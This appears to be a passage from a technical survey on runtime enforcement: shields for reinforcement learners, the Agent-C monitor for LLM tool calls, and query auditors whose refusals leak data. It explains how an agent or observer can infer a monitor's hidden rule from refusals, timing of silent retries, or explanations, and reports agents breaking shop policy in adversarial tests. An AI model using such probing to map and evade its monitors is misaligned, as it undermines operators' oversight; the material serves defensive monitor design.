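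## Monitors that intervene: a water-tank controller and a constrained language agent

Unlike a replay, a shield acts on a live system, so it must intervene before a violation occurs, and the system may detect the intervention. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program called the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually finds a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. Trial and error is risky with real equipment, so the shield blocks dangerous actions.

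Their running example is a hot-water tank whose inlet valve the learner opens and closes. The aim is to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way the learner has to discover. The paper gives these facts about the tank:

- It holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry.
- An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing.
- Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.
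- After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

### The highest level at which the valve may open

The specification requires the water level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres and the valve to respect the holding time. This is a safety property, so an ordinary monitor would detect an overflow, but only when it happened. A monitor that looked only one second ahead could still allow an overflow. At 96 litres, opening the valve brings the level to at most 98 after one second, which is within the limit, but the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 102.

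The shield therefore has to assume the worst flows for the whole holding time, with 2 litres per second coming in and nothing going out. If the valve opens at level h, the level can rise to h + 3 × 2. The model of the tank treats anything above 99 litres as a failure, so the condition is

h + 6 ≤ 99, which gives h ≤ 93.

Closing the valve stops inflow for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away. The model treats any level below 1 litre as a failure, so the valve may close only when the tank holds at least 4 litres.

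Taken literally, the formula would permit opening at 93.5 litres, since the level could then reach only 99.5. The shield forbids it because the model represents 99.5 litres and an overflow the same way. This detail of the encoding changes what the shield permits, much as the round bracket changes what the deletion rule permits.

### Solving a game against the worst case

A person can do this calculation by hand for a tank. Alshiekh and colleagues give an algorithm that does it for any safety property and any finite model of the surroundings. For the tank, the algorithm combines a state machine that tracks the specification, including how long the valve has held its setting, with one that describes how the water level can change. The combined machine has 602 states.

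The algorithm treats this machine as a two-player game. In each turn, the environment chooses the next observation, then the system chooses an action. The system wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. Treating the water tank's flows as an opponent's moves covers every possible combination of flows.

To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the safe states. It strikes out each state from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to strike out. The states that survive form the winning region. For the upper limit of the tank, the rounds look like this:

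| Seconds for which the valve must still stay open | Highest level from which the system can prevent an overflow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 litres |
| 1 | 97 litres |
| 2 | 95 litres |
| 3 | 93 litres |

The last row applies to a valve that has just opened. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open for another second if the tank holds at most 97 litres, because it can close straight afterwards. The boundary therefore depends on how long the valve has been open as well as on the water level.

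The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game in the winning region whatever the environment does next. This makes the shield stricter than the specification. For example, if the valve opens at 95 litres while water flows both in and out at 1 litre per second, the level does not change and the trace complies. In the three-valued semantics of Bauer and colleagues, the verdict when the valve opens is "undecided". The shield blocks the action anyway, because by the time the verdict became "violated" it would be too late to prevent the violation.

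Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the learner at least one action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, meaning that it forbids only actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the model.

Both proofs assume that the model is accurate. If a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, the level could pass 99 after the valve opened at 93. The construction counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the system, so the shield need not forbid anything after such an observation. An operator would probably prefer an alarm.

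### Before the choice or after it

Two kinds of shield can use the same winning region. A preemptive shield sends the learner a list of the permitted actions before each choice. A post-posed shield checks each action after the learner chooses it, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) calls these two placements pre-shielding and post-shielding.

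Both prevent the same violations, but one reveals more about the boundary than the other. Suppose the valve has been closed long enough that the holding time no longer matters.

| Level and choice | What a preemptive shield discloses | What a post-posed shield discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 93 litres, learner opens | Opening and staying closed are both permitted | Opening is permitted |
| 94 litres, learner tries to open | Only staying closed is permitted, so the learner cannot choose to open | The valve stayed closed, so opening is forbidden |
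| 94 litres, learner keeps the valve closed | Only staying closed is permitted | Staying closed is permitted; nothing about opening |

With a preemptive shield, the learner can infer the limit from the lists of permitted actions, because "open" is listed at 93 litres but not at 94. To find the same limit with a post-posed shield, it has to try opening at both levels.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in which the learner ranks several actions and the post-posed shield carries out the first safe one. If the shield carries out the third action, this reveals to the learner that the first two were unsafe, but not whether any lower-ranked actions were safe.

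A trained learner doesn't need to know that a post-posed shield exists. During training, however, it receives the action that was carried out and can compare it with its own choice to detect a replacement. In general, the paper's argument that learning still converges also assumes that the learner can see the shield's internal state, which for the tank includes the remaining holding time.

### What a penalty teaches the learner

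Suppose at 95 litres the learner chooses to open the valve and a post-posed shield keeps it closed. The learner then receives a reward for keeping the valve closed, an action it did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score the rejected choice.

The first is to penalize the learner. It learns to avoid opening the valve at 95 litres, and after enough interventions its policy contains a rough copy of the shield's boundary at the levels it has visited. It learns the limit of 93 litres rather than the physical limit of 100, because the shield never lets the tank overflow. Such a penalty is the simplest case of using a verdict as a training reward.

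The second is to give the rejected action the same reward as the action that replaced it. Opening the valve at 95 litres then earns as much as keeping it closed, so the final policy may still select it. The learner doesn't learn where the boundary is and in effect treats the shield as part of how the valve works.

The shield is still needed after training with either method. A policy trained with penalties is not guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action, and one trained without them is likely to take some. An operator who ran the policy trained without penalties on a tank with no shield could expect an overflow.

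Penalties can also make the policy worse. In a small grid world where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Learners that received penalties or chose one action at a time settled on longer or otherwise worse paths. In the tank, shielded and unshielded learners both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it sooner. In a simulated car, the shielded learner never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

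### Shields for risk and for incomplete information

The main drawback of a shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody has to supply the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this work for a family of simulated grid worlds. A single command in the training script generates the model from the simulation, so the user doesn't have to write or read it. The software then computes the shield once, before training starts. This works because the environment is itself a program, but nobody has such a program for the customers of a bank.

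The paper also tests shields that tolerate some risk. In one environment, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, so an action may carry a small chance of disaster, and the shield compares that chance with a threshold. The operator has to choose this threshold, which adds another number to the boundary. In a second environment, an adversary chases the agent and the shield again assumes the worst case, so the agent doesn't have to learn to escape by trial and error.

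*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extends shields to learners that see only part of the state. A shield has to be stricter when its information is poor. For example, if the tank's gauge could be wrong by 2 litres, a shield that relied on it would have to forbid opening at any reading above 91, because the true level might be above 93.

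### Agent-C's rules for customer service

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply enforcement to language models that use tools. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call before it runs. Its rule language has five basic forms:

- Before: every call to one tool needs an earlier call to another.
- After: every call to one tool needs a later call to another.
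- Seq: the run must contain a call to one tool followed by a call to another.
- Forall: every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

Rules can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". One rule for an online shop lets the agent fetch the details of an order only after it has looked up the customer by email and found that this customer owns the order. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, with positions in the trace in place of temporal operators. Slightly simplified, the result is

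∀t. ( tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t. ( tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t)) ) )

This has the same form as the deletion rule, but the positions are numbered by call, not by hour, so the rule would need another way to express a 24-hour limit.

The value owner(order(t)) comes from the shop's database. The tool developers write small read-only functions to look up such values, which gives Agent-C some of the system state that the recorded benchmarks lacked. But a rule can still be inaccurate even when these lookups are available. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The printed condition for gift cards checks only that the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks that the card exists, the formula is weaker than the policy.

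### How the solver check works

Agent-C checks every proposed call using Z3, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. For a model with open weights, the steps are as follows.

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and has the model redo any that are wrong.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant database values and adds the call provisionally to the trace.
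3. Z3 determines whether any trace that begins this way can satisfy the specification.
4. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the text of the call and has the model generate another.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C issues a call to a dummy tool named `emit_error`, with a message that lists possible reasons for the failure.

The paper's abstract describes the solver as working during generation, but in the published algorithm the temporal check runs only after the call is complete. Outsiders lack the access needed to rewind part of a commercial model's answer, so with these models Agent-C resubmits the whole prompt.

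Step 3 requires only that some continuation complies, so it blocks a call exactly when the verdict would be "violated". The tank's shield has a stricter test, which requires that the system can ensure compliance whatever the environment does. Step 3's weaker test is enough for rules about the past, because the agent can always comply by making no further calls.

"After" rules are different because Agent-C can detect a violation but can't make the agent comply. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because it can still close the file later. If the agent then tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error status. The proof that finished runs comply covers only runs that end without this status.

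### What the language model can observe

Agent-C mostly resembles a post-posed shield, because it checks each call after the model proposes it. If a call is forbidden, Agent-C keeps asking the model for proposals and carries out the first one that complies, rather than choosing a replacement itself. This is much like the ranking version of the tank's shield, which goes down the learner's list. From the tools' side, Agent-C looks like a preemptive shield, since no forbidden call reaches them.

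The model can learn about the boundary from several sources. In the tests, the unrestricted agents' system prompt included the shop's policy in plain English, and presumably so did the prompt for the agents under Agent-C. Only the monitor had access to the formal rules. When Agent-C deletes a rejected call and the next attempt succeeds, the conversation contains no trace of the rejection. Only `emit_error` adds a verdict to the model's input, with a list of possible reasons instead of the rule itself. (How much a written reason should disclose is a separate problem.) The model's weights do not change, so it carries nothing over to the next conversation.

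The silent retries may matter less than the design suggests. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt. Resubmitting an unchanged prompt should then usually reproduce the rejected call, in which case the error message probably led to most of the corrections.

The models could break the policy even when it was in their instructions. In one test, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account after paying by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, which the policy prohibited, when it ran without Agent-C; with it, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The check works even if the model has been given the rule, because having the rule does not let the model change the payment record.

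This protection does not extend to policies that require the customer's explicit confirmation. For these, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent itself calls to record that the customer agreed. Agent-C can verify that the agent called the tool before acting, but not that the customer agreed, which is the weakness Ferrando warns about.

### Conformance, harm and cost

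Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which a simulated customer wants something the policy forbids. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and two commercial models from 2025, and ran everything three times. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes while following it. Harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent carries out the forbidden plan.

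With Agent-C, every model had 100 per cent conformance and zero harm in both settings. The table gives the other figures as percentages, with retail first and airline second.

| Model | Conformance on ordinary tasks without Agent-C | Harm without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5 / 34.7 | 17.6 / 15.0 | 11.3 / 12.0 | 42.1 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 / 30.7 | 22.9 / 13.7 | 17.5 / 14.7 | 52.8 / 35.2 |
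| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 / 35.3 | 13.7 / 5.9 | 25.5 / 17.3 | 53.3 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 / 70.0 | 29.4 / 11.8 | 76.5 / 42.0 | 80.5 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 / 71.3 | 3.9 / 2.0 | 71.0 / 38.0 | 73.6 / 42.8 |

The perfect conformance is the least surprising result, because Agent-C releases only calls that satisfy its formulas, and the team wrote those formulas from the same policies that define conformance. The score confirms that the software works as proved, but it is weak evidence that the formulas capture the policies. An agent that refused every request could also reach 100 per cent conformance and zero harm.

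The harm figures are more informative, because the team separately listed the forbidden actions for each adversarial task. But 17 tasks is a small sample. An agent with a true harm rate of 16 per cent would get through 17 independent tasks without harm about one time in 20.

Utility rose for every model, most of all for the small ones, which is the best evidence that the blocking did not simply stop the agents from working. Part of the rise comes from the definition of utility, which counts a task completed against the policy as a failure, but an agent still has to finish the task in a permitted way to score higher. Even with Agent-C, more than half of the airline tasks failed.

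Kamath and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models with two other guardrails, using the same policies. AgentSpec, which checks handwritten rules, reached 84.1 per cent conformance and 37.4 per cent utility on the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B. DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against the English policy, reached 77.1 per cent conformance and 9.6 per cent utility. On the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C, at 38.7 per cent.

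Agent-C slows the agent down but needs little extra memory. Averaged over the ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 without, an increase of 44 per cent. The relative delay is larger for smaller models, and Qwen3-8B took more than twice as long on the retail tasks with Agent-C. Peak graphics memory for Qwen3-32B rose only from 67.7 to 69.7 gigabytes.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the English policy. With Qwen3-8B on the ordinary tasks, these rules gave the same conformance and utility as the handwritten ones, but the two sets may not be equivalent. In the example the paper prints, the handwritten rule lets the agent fetch a customer's details only if that customer was the one identified. The authentication clause in the generated rule appears to let the agent fetch any customer's details after any successful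 lookup. The crude deletion rule had the same fault, which ordinary tasks would rarely expose.

### Stopping, suppressing and inserting

How much a monitor can enforce depends on its power over each kind of action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
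|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file; opening the tank's valve |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email; receiving a user's input |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before processing a request |
| Observable | No | No | Water flowing out of the tank |

A customer's approval is suppressible in this sense because a monitor could keep it from reaching the agent but cannot give it on the customer's behalf.

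A monitor's simplest reaction is to stop the run. As Khoury and Hallé recount, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop the run before an action can enforce exactly the safety properties. A monitor that suppresses individual actions can also enforce safety properties, and it lets the system carry on. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), Aceto, Cassar and colleagues prove this for the safety part of a very general logic and show how to generate the monitors automatically. In one of their examples, a server must answer each request before it accepts the next, and the monitor suppresses any request that arrives too early.

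A monitor that can also hold actions back can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the system. For example, no finite trace violates the rule that every payment must eventually have a log entry, so a monitor that can only stop the system cannot enforce it. A monitor that can hold actions back could keep each payment in a queue and release it only together with its log entry. Monitors that can delay actions without limit can enforce all safety properties and some properties that require something good to happen eventually.

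The monitor loses this power when an action needs a response from outside. Khoury and Hallé quote an example from Jay Ligatti and colleagues, in which a program sends an email and then acts on the reply. The monitor cannot withhold the email until it sees whether the program misuses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Most of a language agent's tool calls are like this, because the agent needs the result of one call to choose the next. Agent-C therefore can't wait for the agent to close a file before letting it open the file.

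Events that a monitor can observe but not control cause a different difficulty. The usual definition of enforcement requires soundness, meaning that every resulting run obeys the rule, and transparency, meaning that the monitor leaves runs that already obey the rule essentially unchanged. The tank's shield cannot satisfy both because it does not control the outflow. To be sound, it must block some openings that would have been harmless. The guarantee of least interference is the best available substitute for transparency.

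Suppression is also hard to hide from an agent when the blocked call should return a result. The agent may not detect a dropped call to a log that never replies. But if the monitor drops a request for a customer's order, the agent receives an error, an invented result or nothing, and it can infer from an error or a missing result that something blocked the call. Agent-C avoids this disclosure with silent retries, which discard the rejected call before it enters the conversation.

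## A database auditor whose refusals disclosed the data

A refusal can disclose much more than that a request was blocked. The clearest example is in statistical databases, which hold records about individuals, such as salaries or diagnoses, but answer only questions about groups. A researcher may ask for a department's total salary but not for one person's salary. Combining the answers to permitted questions can still reveal one person's data, so a program called a query auditor checks each new query against the earlier ones and refuses it if the answer would expose an individual's value.

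*A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) informally describes auditing as examining past actions to check whether they conformed to official policies. By that description, a query auditor is a runtime monitor. Its trace is the sequence of queries and answers, its specification is a privacy rule, and its reaction is to refuse to answer.

In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim found a flaw in earlier auditors. If an auditor looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse, its refusals depend on the confidential data, so the questioner can infer information about the data from a refusal. The title of the 2013 journal version, *Denials leak information*, summarizes this flaw.

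### Three numbers

In the standard example, a database holds three real numbers, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and a breach occurs if the questioner can work out any of them exactly. Shmatikov credits the example to Nissim in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides.

1. The questioner asks for the sum. The auditor answers 15, which fits infinitely many triples.
2. The questioner asks for the maximum. The auditor refuses.

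The maximum cannot be below 5, because the sum would then be below 15. If it were above 5, the answer would be harmless. With a maximum of 9, for instance, the other two numbers add up to 6, but the questioner could not tell which number is which. If the maximum is exactly 5, all three numbers must be 5. The auditor therefore had a reason to refuse only if the maximum was 5, so the refusal reveals that d₁ = d₂ = d₃ = 5, just as the answer would have.

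A refusal can also expose data when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, every value lies between 0 and 100, and a breach occurs if the questioner can narrow a value down to an interval of length 1. (The slides give the condition as "± 1", but their numbers fit an interval of length 1.) The auditor refuses to give d₁ + d₂. It would refuse only if the sum were at most 1 or at least 199, so both values are either in [0, 1] or in [99, 100]. The questioner then asks for d₂ + d₃, and the auditor answers 50, which is harmless on its own. But d₂ can then be at most 50, so d₁ and d₂ must be in [0, 1] and d₃ in [49, 50], which breaches the privacy of all three people.

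The auditor made two mistakes: it disclosed information by refusing, and it then did not account for that disclosure when it evaluated the second query. Kenthapadi (2006) reports in his doctoral thesis that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

### Why random refusals do not help

An obvious repair is to refuse some harmless queries at random, so that a refusal no longer proves anything. Suppose the three values are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the questioner considers all triples equally likely. Learning that the sum is 15 leaves 91 possible triples, so the chance that all three values are 5 is 1 in 91.

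Suppose the auditor always refuses to give the maximum for the triple (5, 5, 5) and refuses at random in 10 per cent of the other cases. On average it then refuses for 1 + 9 = 10 of the 91 triples, so after a refusal the chance of (5, 5, 5) is 1 in 10. The questioner is no longer certain, but (5, 5, 5) is still about nine times as likely as it was before the refusal. If the auditor refuses half of the harmless cases, the chance after a refusal is 1 in 46, which is still about double the original. A refusal reveals nothing only if the auditor refuses in every case.

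If the auditor makes a new random choice each time it receives a harmless query, a user can find out whether a query is dangerous by repeating it, since only harmless queries will eventually be answered. To prevent this, the auditor would have to remember its random refusals and recognise the same question in different words, which can be very hard in a rich query language.

### Decisions the questioner could have made

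Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is simulatable auditing. An auditor is simulatable if another program, the simulator, can reproduce its decisions using only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. The auditor has access to the database and the simulator does not. (If the auditor makes random choices, the simulator has to match the probabilities of its decisions.)

The questioner already has all the simulator's inputs and could have run it before asking. The questioner therefore learns nothing new about the data from a refusal, even if the auditor's program is public.

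A simulatable auditor checks every answer consistent with the earlier ones, rather than only the true answer as the old auditor does, and refuses if any of them would expose a value. In the example with three real numbers, the sum of 15 leaves 5 as a possible maximum, and that answer would reveal that all three numbers are 5. The auditor therefore refuses to give the maximum whatever the data are.

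The drawback is that the auditor also refuses harmless queries. If the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, revealing the maximum would expose nobody, but the auditor still refuses to give it. It refuses this query for every triple with a sum of 15 to protect only one of them. The order of the questions also matters, because someone who needs the sum can lose access to it by first asking for the maximum, even if the maximum is less important to them. The auditor answers that first question but then has to refuse the sum, since a sum of three times the maximum would expose all three numbers.

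The same approach works for rules about probability. The slides *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* propose a policy that rejects a query if the answer would lead the questioner to assign a probability above 15 per cent to the actual secret. Suppose the secret is someone's age, the ages from 21 to 30 are equally likely, and the question is whether the person is at least 29. A "no" leaves eight ages at 12.5 per cent each, which the policy permits, but a "yes" leaves two ages at 50 per cent each, which it forbids. If the system rejected the question only when the answer was "yes", a rejection would reveal that the person is 29 or 30. The slides propose checking the limit for every possible secret, so the system would reject this question whatever the person's age.

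*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that works out everything a refusal discloses and uses this, along with the answers, to judge later queries. This addresses the second mistake in the interval example. With the three numbers, however, a single refusal discloses everything, so the auditor has to check what a refusal would disclose before it refuses.

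### Maximum and sum queries

Kenthapadi and colleagues show that a simulatable auditor can handle maximum queries under the classical definition of privacy, where a breach means the questioner learns a value exactly. The auditor has infinitely many possible answers to check, but only their order relative to the earlier answers matters.

Suppose the auditor has disclosed that the larger of d₁ and d₂ is 9, and the questioner now asks for the larger of d₁ and d₃. There are three cases.

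| Possible answer | What the questioner could work out |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | d₁ is below 9, so d₂ must be 9 |
| Exactly 9 | No exact value: either d₁ is 9, or d₂ and d₃ both are |
| Above 9 | d₁ is at most 9, so d₃ must equal the answer |

Two of the cases cause a breach, so the auditor refuses. It would answer a query for the larger of d₃ and d₄, because no answer could show which of the two is larger. More earlier answers create more cases, but the number is always finite, with one case for each earlier value and one for each interval between, below or above those values.

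If the values are real numbers without known limits, an auditor can decide whether to answer a sum query without looking at the data. Whether a set of sums exposes someone then depends only on which people each query covers. For example, a questioner who has the sum of d₁, d₂ and d₃ and then gets the sum of d₁ and d₂ can subtract to find d₃, whatever the numbers are. The classical method for sums already decides this way, so it is simulatable.

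Known limits on the values change this. Shmatikov gives the sums x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Over the real numbers they have many solutions, but if every value is 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and z = w = 1. Even a single sum can expose people, because x + y = 2 means that both values are 1. Every sum of this kind has a possible answer that reveals the values, so a simulatable auditor that followed the classical definition would have to refuse every sum. It would also have refused the first question about the three whole numbers from 0 to 10, because a sum of 0 or 30 reveals all three.

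The classical definition is also too weak because it counts a breach only when the questioner learns an exact value. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore introduced a probabilistic definition, which requires the probability that a value lies in any small interval to be about the same before and after the answers. For sum queries, their auditor draws random databases that fit the earlier answers, computes the new answer in each, and refuses if too many of these answers would shift the probabilities too far. The draws use only what the questioner already has, so this auditor is simulatable too. Unlike the strict version, it can answer a query when a dangerous answer is possible but very unlikely. However, its guarantee depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

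Later database research went beyond deciding when to refuse. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with databases whose open data may give clues to their sensitive data. It criticises earlier methods that detect and refuse leaking queries or protect only against exact reconstruction. It adopts a stronger standard, full deniability, under which the questioner should learn nothing about the sensitive data.

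### When the rule is the secret

The database's privacy rule can be public because the secret is the data. On the file server from the first example, the agent already has a record of its own deletions and perhaps of the approvals, but the operator may want to hide the rule's time limit.

With this reversal, simulatability would require that an observer who doesn't know the rule could predict every visible reaction. That is possible only if the hidden part of the rule has no effect on those reactions. So although a simulatable auditor can still protect the data, a shield can't be simulatable with respect to a hidden limit that it enforces by visible refusals.

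Suppose an observer knows the trace and thinks the monitor's age limit for approvals is either 24 or 48 hours. The agent tries to delete a file using an approval that is 30 hours old. If the monitor always applies its rule correctly, a refusal shows that the limit is 24 hours, and a deletion shows that it is 48. The observer learns nothing only when every limit it considers possible would lead to the same reaction, in which case it could have predicted the reaction.

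The information a monitor's reaction discloses about its rule can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If the observer thinks a refusal is as likely as not, the reaction discloses one bit. If the observer is already 99 per cent sure of the reaction, it discloses about 0.08 bits on average. An observer who sees the refusal but only part of the trace learns less, because it cannot be sure what the monitor was reacting to.

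An operator can still use the auditor's test by blocking every action that any possible rule would forbid. Suppose everyone knows that the limit on an approval's age is a whole number of hours from 1 to 1,024, but only the operator knows that it is 24. A shield that followed this test would permit a deletion only if the approval was less than an hour old. It would disclose nothing about the limit, but it would block every deletion the real rule permits with an approval between 1 and 24 hours old. The operator could instead block only deletions with approvals at least 1,024 hours old and silently log the other violations. That would also disclose nothing, but it would let nearly all violations through.

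Publishing a narrower range reduces the drawbacks of both options. If the operator announces that the limit lies between 12 and 48 hours, the cautious shield can permit any deletion with an approval less than 12 hours old. But the announcement also reveals that the limit is one of only 37 values.

### How many verdicts identify a rule

A simple count limits how fast yes-or-no verdicts can disclose a rule. One verdict has two possible values, two verdicts have four possible combinations, and T verdicts have 2ᵀ. Each combination can single out at most one rule, so

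T verdicts can distinguish at most 2ᵀ rules.

If 1,024 limits are possible, an observer needs at least ten verdicts to be sure of identifying the right one. Nine verdicts, each with two possible values, have only 512 combinations, so at least two limits must produce the same combination, and the observer could not tell those limits apart. This is true even if the observer chooses each action after seeing the previous verdict.

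A lucky observer can identify the limit from just two verdicts, if one deletion passes on an approval 23 hours old and the next fails on one 24 hours old. But if all 1,024 limits are equally likely at the start, the chance of naming the right one after T verdicts is at most 2ᵀ/1,024, which is under 1 per cent after three.

Ten is a small number for an agent that deletes hundreds of files a day, and several things can make the real number smaller still:

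- The possible limits are rarely equally likely. An observer would guess 24 hours well before 617.
- Reactions may have more than two values. If the agent can distinguish "permitted", "permitted with a warning" and "refused", T reactions can distinguish up to 3ᵀ rules, and the minimum drops from ten to seven.
- Observers can pool what they have seen. Ten users with one refusal or permission each have ten verdicts among them.
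- A refusal may come with an explanation. One that quotes the limit discloses it at once, so operators need to control explanations separately.

The bound applies even to a cryptographic protocol that reveals only a one-bit verdict, because the bound counts the verdict itself.

The count also overstates the safety of complicated rules. Identifying a rule with twenty hidden numbers may take hundreds of verdicts, but an observer rarely needs the whole rule. Someone who cares about a single kind of action only needs to know whether it is allowed, and one verdict can be enough.

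### Later, fewer or private verdicts

An operator can disclose less by changing when verdicts become visible, how many there are, or who receives them. The main drawback is that the monitor may no longer be able to prevent breaches. The database literature distinguishes online auditors, which check each query before answering and can prevent a breach, from offline auditors, which examine queries already answered and, as Shmatikov notes, can only detect a breach afterward. A monitor that withholds its verdict while the action goes ahead becomes an offline auditor.

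Delay leaves the number of verdicts unchanged, but it stops the observer from using one verdict to choose the next action. This makes a large difference for a rule with a single threshold. If the agent has to make ten deletions before it receives any verdict, the verdicts can distinguish at most 11 possible limits, because approvals of ten different ages divide the limits into at most 11 groups. Ten immediate verdicts might distinguish 1,024. To be sure of identifying one limit among 1,024 from a single round of delayed verdicts, an observer would need at least 1,023 deletions. If the verdicts arrive every evening, however, the observer can use each day's results the next day, and delay loses much of its advantage over a longer period.

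Batching reduces the number of verdicts. The monitor might report only whether a day's actions included any violation, which is one bit per day however many actions there were. Reporting the number of violations would disclose more. For 100 actions there are 101 possible counts, so the report could disclose up to about 6.7 bits.

Only the operator sees a private verdict, so the agent and its user learn nothing from it until the operator does something they can notice. If the operator always suspends an account within an hour of a violation, the user can learn the verdict by waiting an hour to see whether the account is suspended.

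The table compares these choices for an agent that requests 200 deletions a day for five days.

| Arrangement | Verdicts the agent can observe | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse each forbidden deletion at once | Up to 1,000, each before the next request | Prevents every forbidden deletion |
| Let deletions run and report each verdict in the evening | Up to 1,000, but none on the same day's earlier requests until evening | Prevents none; the operator may be able to restore files that evening |
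| Let deletions run and report once a day whether there was a violation | 5 | Prevents none; the daily report does not identify the file |
| Let deletions run and tell only the operator | None, until the operator visibly responds | Prevents only what the operator stops in time |
| Hold all requests until evening, then carry out all or none | 5 | Prevents every forbidden deletion, but also blocks harmless ones in the same batch |

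A late verdict can't prevent an action, but this matters less if someone can undo the action. If the file server keeps deleted files for a week, a verdict that comes a day late does little harm. A payment or an email may be impossible to take back, so an operator who delays those verdicts accepts the harm in exchange for secrecy.

The method in the last row keeps full prevention with few visible verdicts, but it blocks much harmless work. If each request independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, a batch of 200 contains at least one violation about 87 per cent of the time, so the agent would get almost nothing done. Batches of ten reduce that chance to just under 10 per cent, but they increase the number of verdicts the agent receives over the five days from five to 100. A monitor also cannot hold back a request if the agent needs its result to choose the next step.

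Agent-C's silent retries avoid part of this trade-off, because they prevent the forbidden call at once without giving the model a verdict. But a user who asked for a particular file to be deleted would notice that it was still there. Each retry also takes time, so anyone who can measure the delay may be able to infer that the monitor rejected something.

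## Explaining a denial without exposing the policy

A refusal reveals a little about the rule behind it, and a written reason can reveal far more. But withholding all reasons can also weaken security. Xu (2017) studied how system administrators resolve "access denied" errors and found that many security misconfigurations came from trial and error. Without adequate feedback, administrators worked around the denial and left the system more open than it should have been. Trial and error also produces many verdicts, each of which can reveal a little about the rule, so an operator who withholds reasons to protect the rule may end up disclosing it anyway.

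*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) presents Know, a framework that suggests to a refused user how to get access while protecting the confidential parts of the policy. The paper focuses especially on permissions that depend on circumstances, such as time of day or room temperature, because these change unpredictably and leave users with little idea why a request failed. Know represents the policy as an ordered binary decision diagram and uses cost functions to choose among possible suggestions. A second policy, the meta-policy, governs what the feedback may disclose.

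### A policy as a diagram

Suppose a company keeps a payroll archive on its file server. A user may open the archive if the user is a manager or the time is between 8:00 and 18:00, provided that the security team has not flagged the user's account. All staff know the conditions on role and time. The flag is confidential, since an employee who learned of an investigation might destroy evidence. In symbols, the policy is

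permit = (manager ∨ office hours) ∧ ¬flagged

A binary decision diagram represents such a formula as a chart of yes-or-no questions. You start at the top, follow the arrow for each answer, and end at "permit" or "deny". The diagram is ordered if the questions come in the same order on every path. A full tree for three questions has seven question boxes (one, then two, then four) and eight endpoints.

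Most of that tree is redundant. Merging any identical parts and dropping any question whose two answers lead to the same place reduces it to three boxes.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the user a manager? | Go to question 3 | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Is it office hours? | Go to question 3 | Deny |
| 3. Is the account flagged? | Deny | Permit |

Managers skip question 2 because the time doesn't affect their result. A clerk at night reaches "deny" before question 3 because the flag can no longer change the result.

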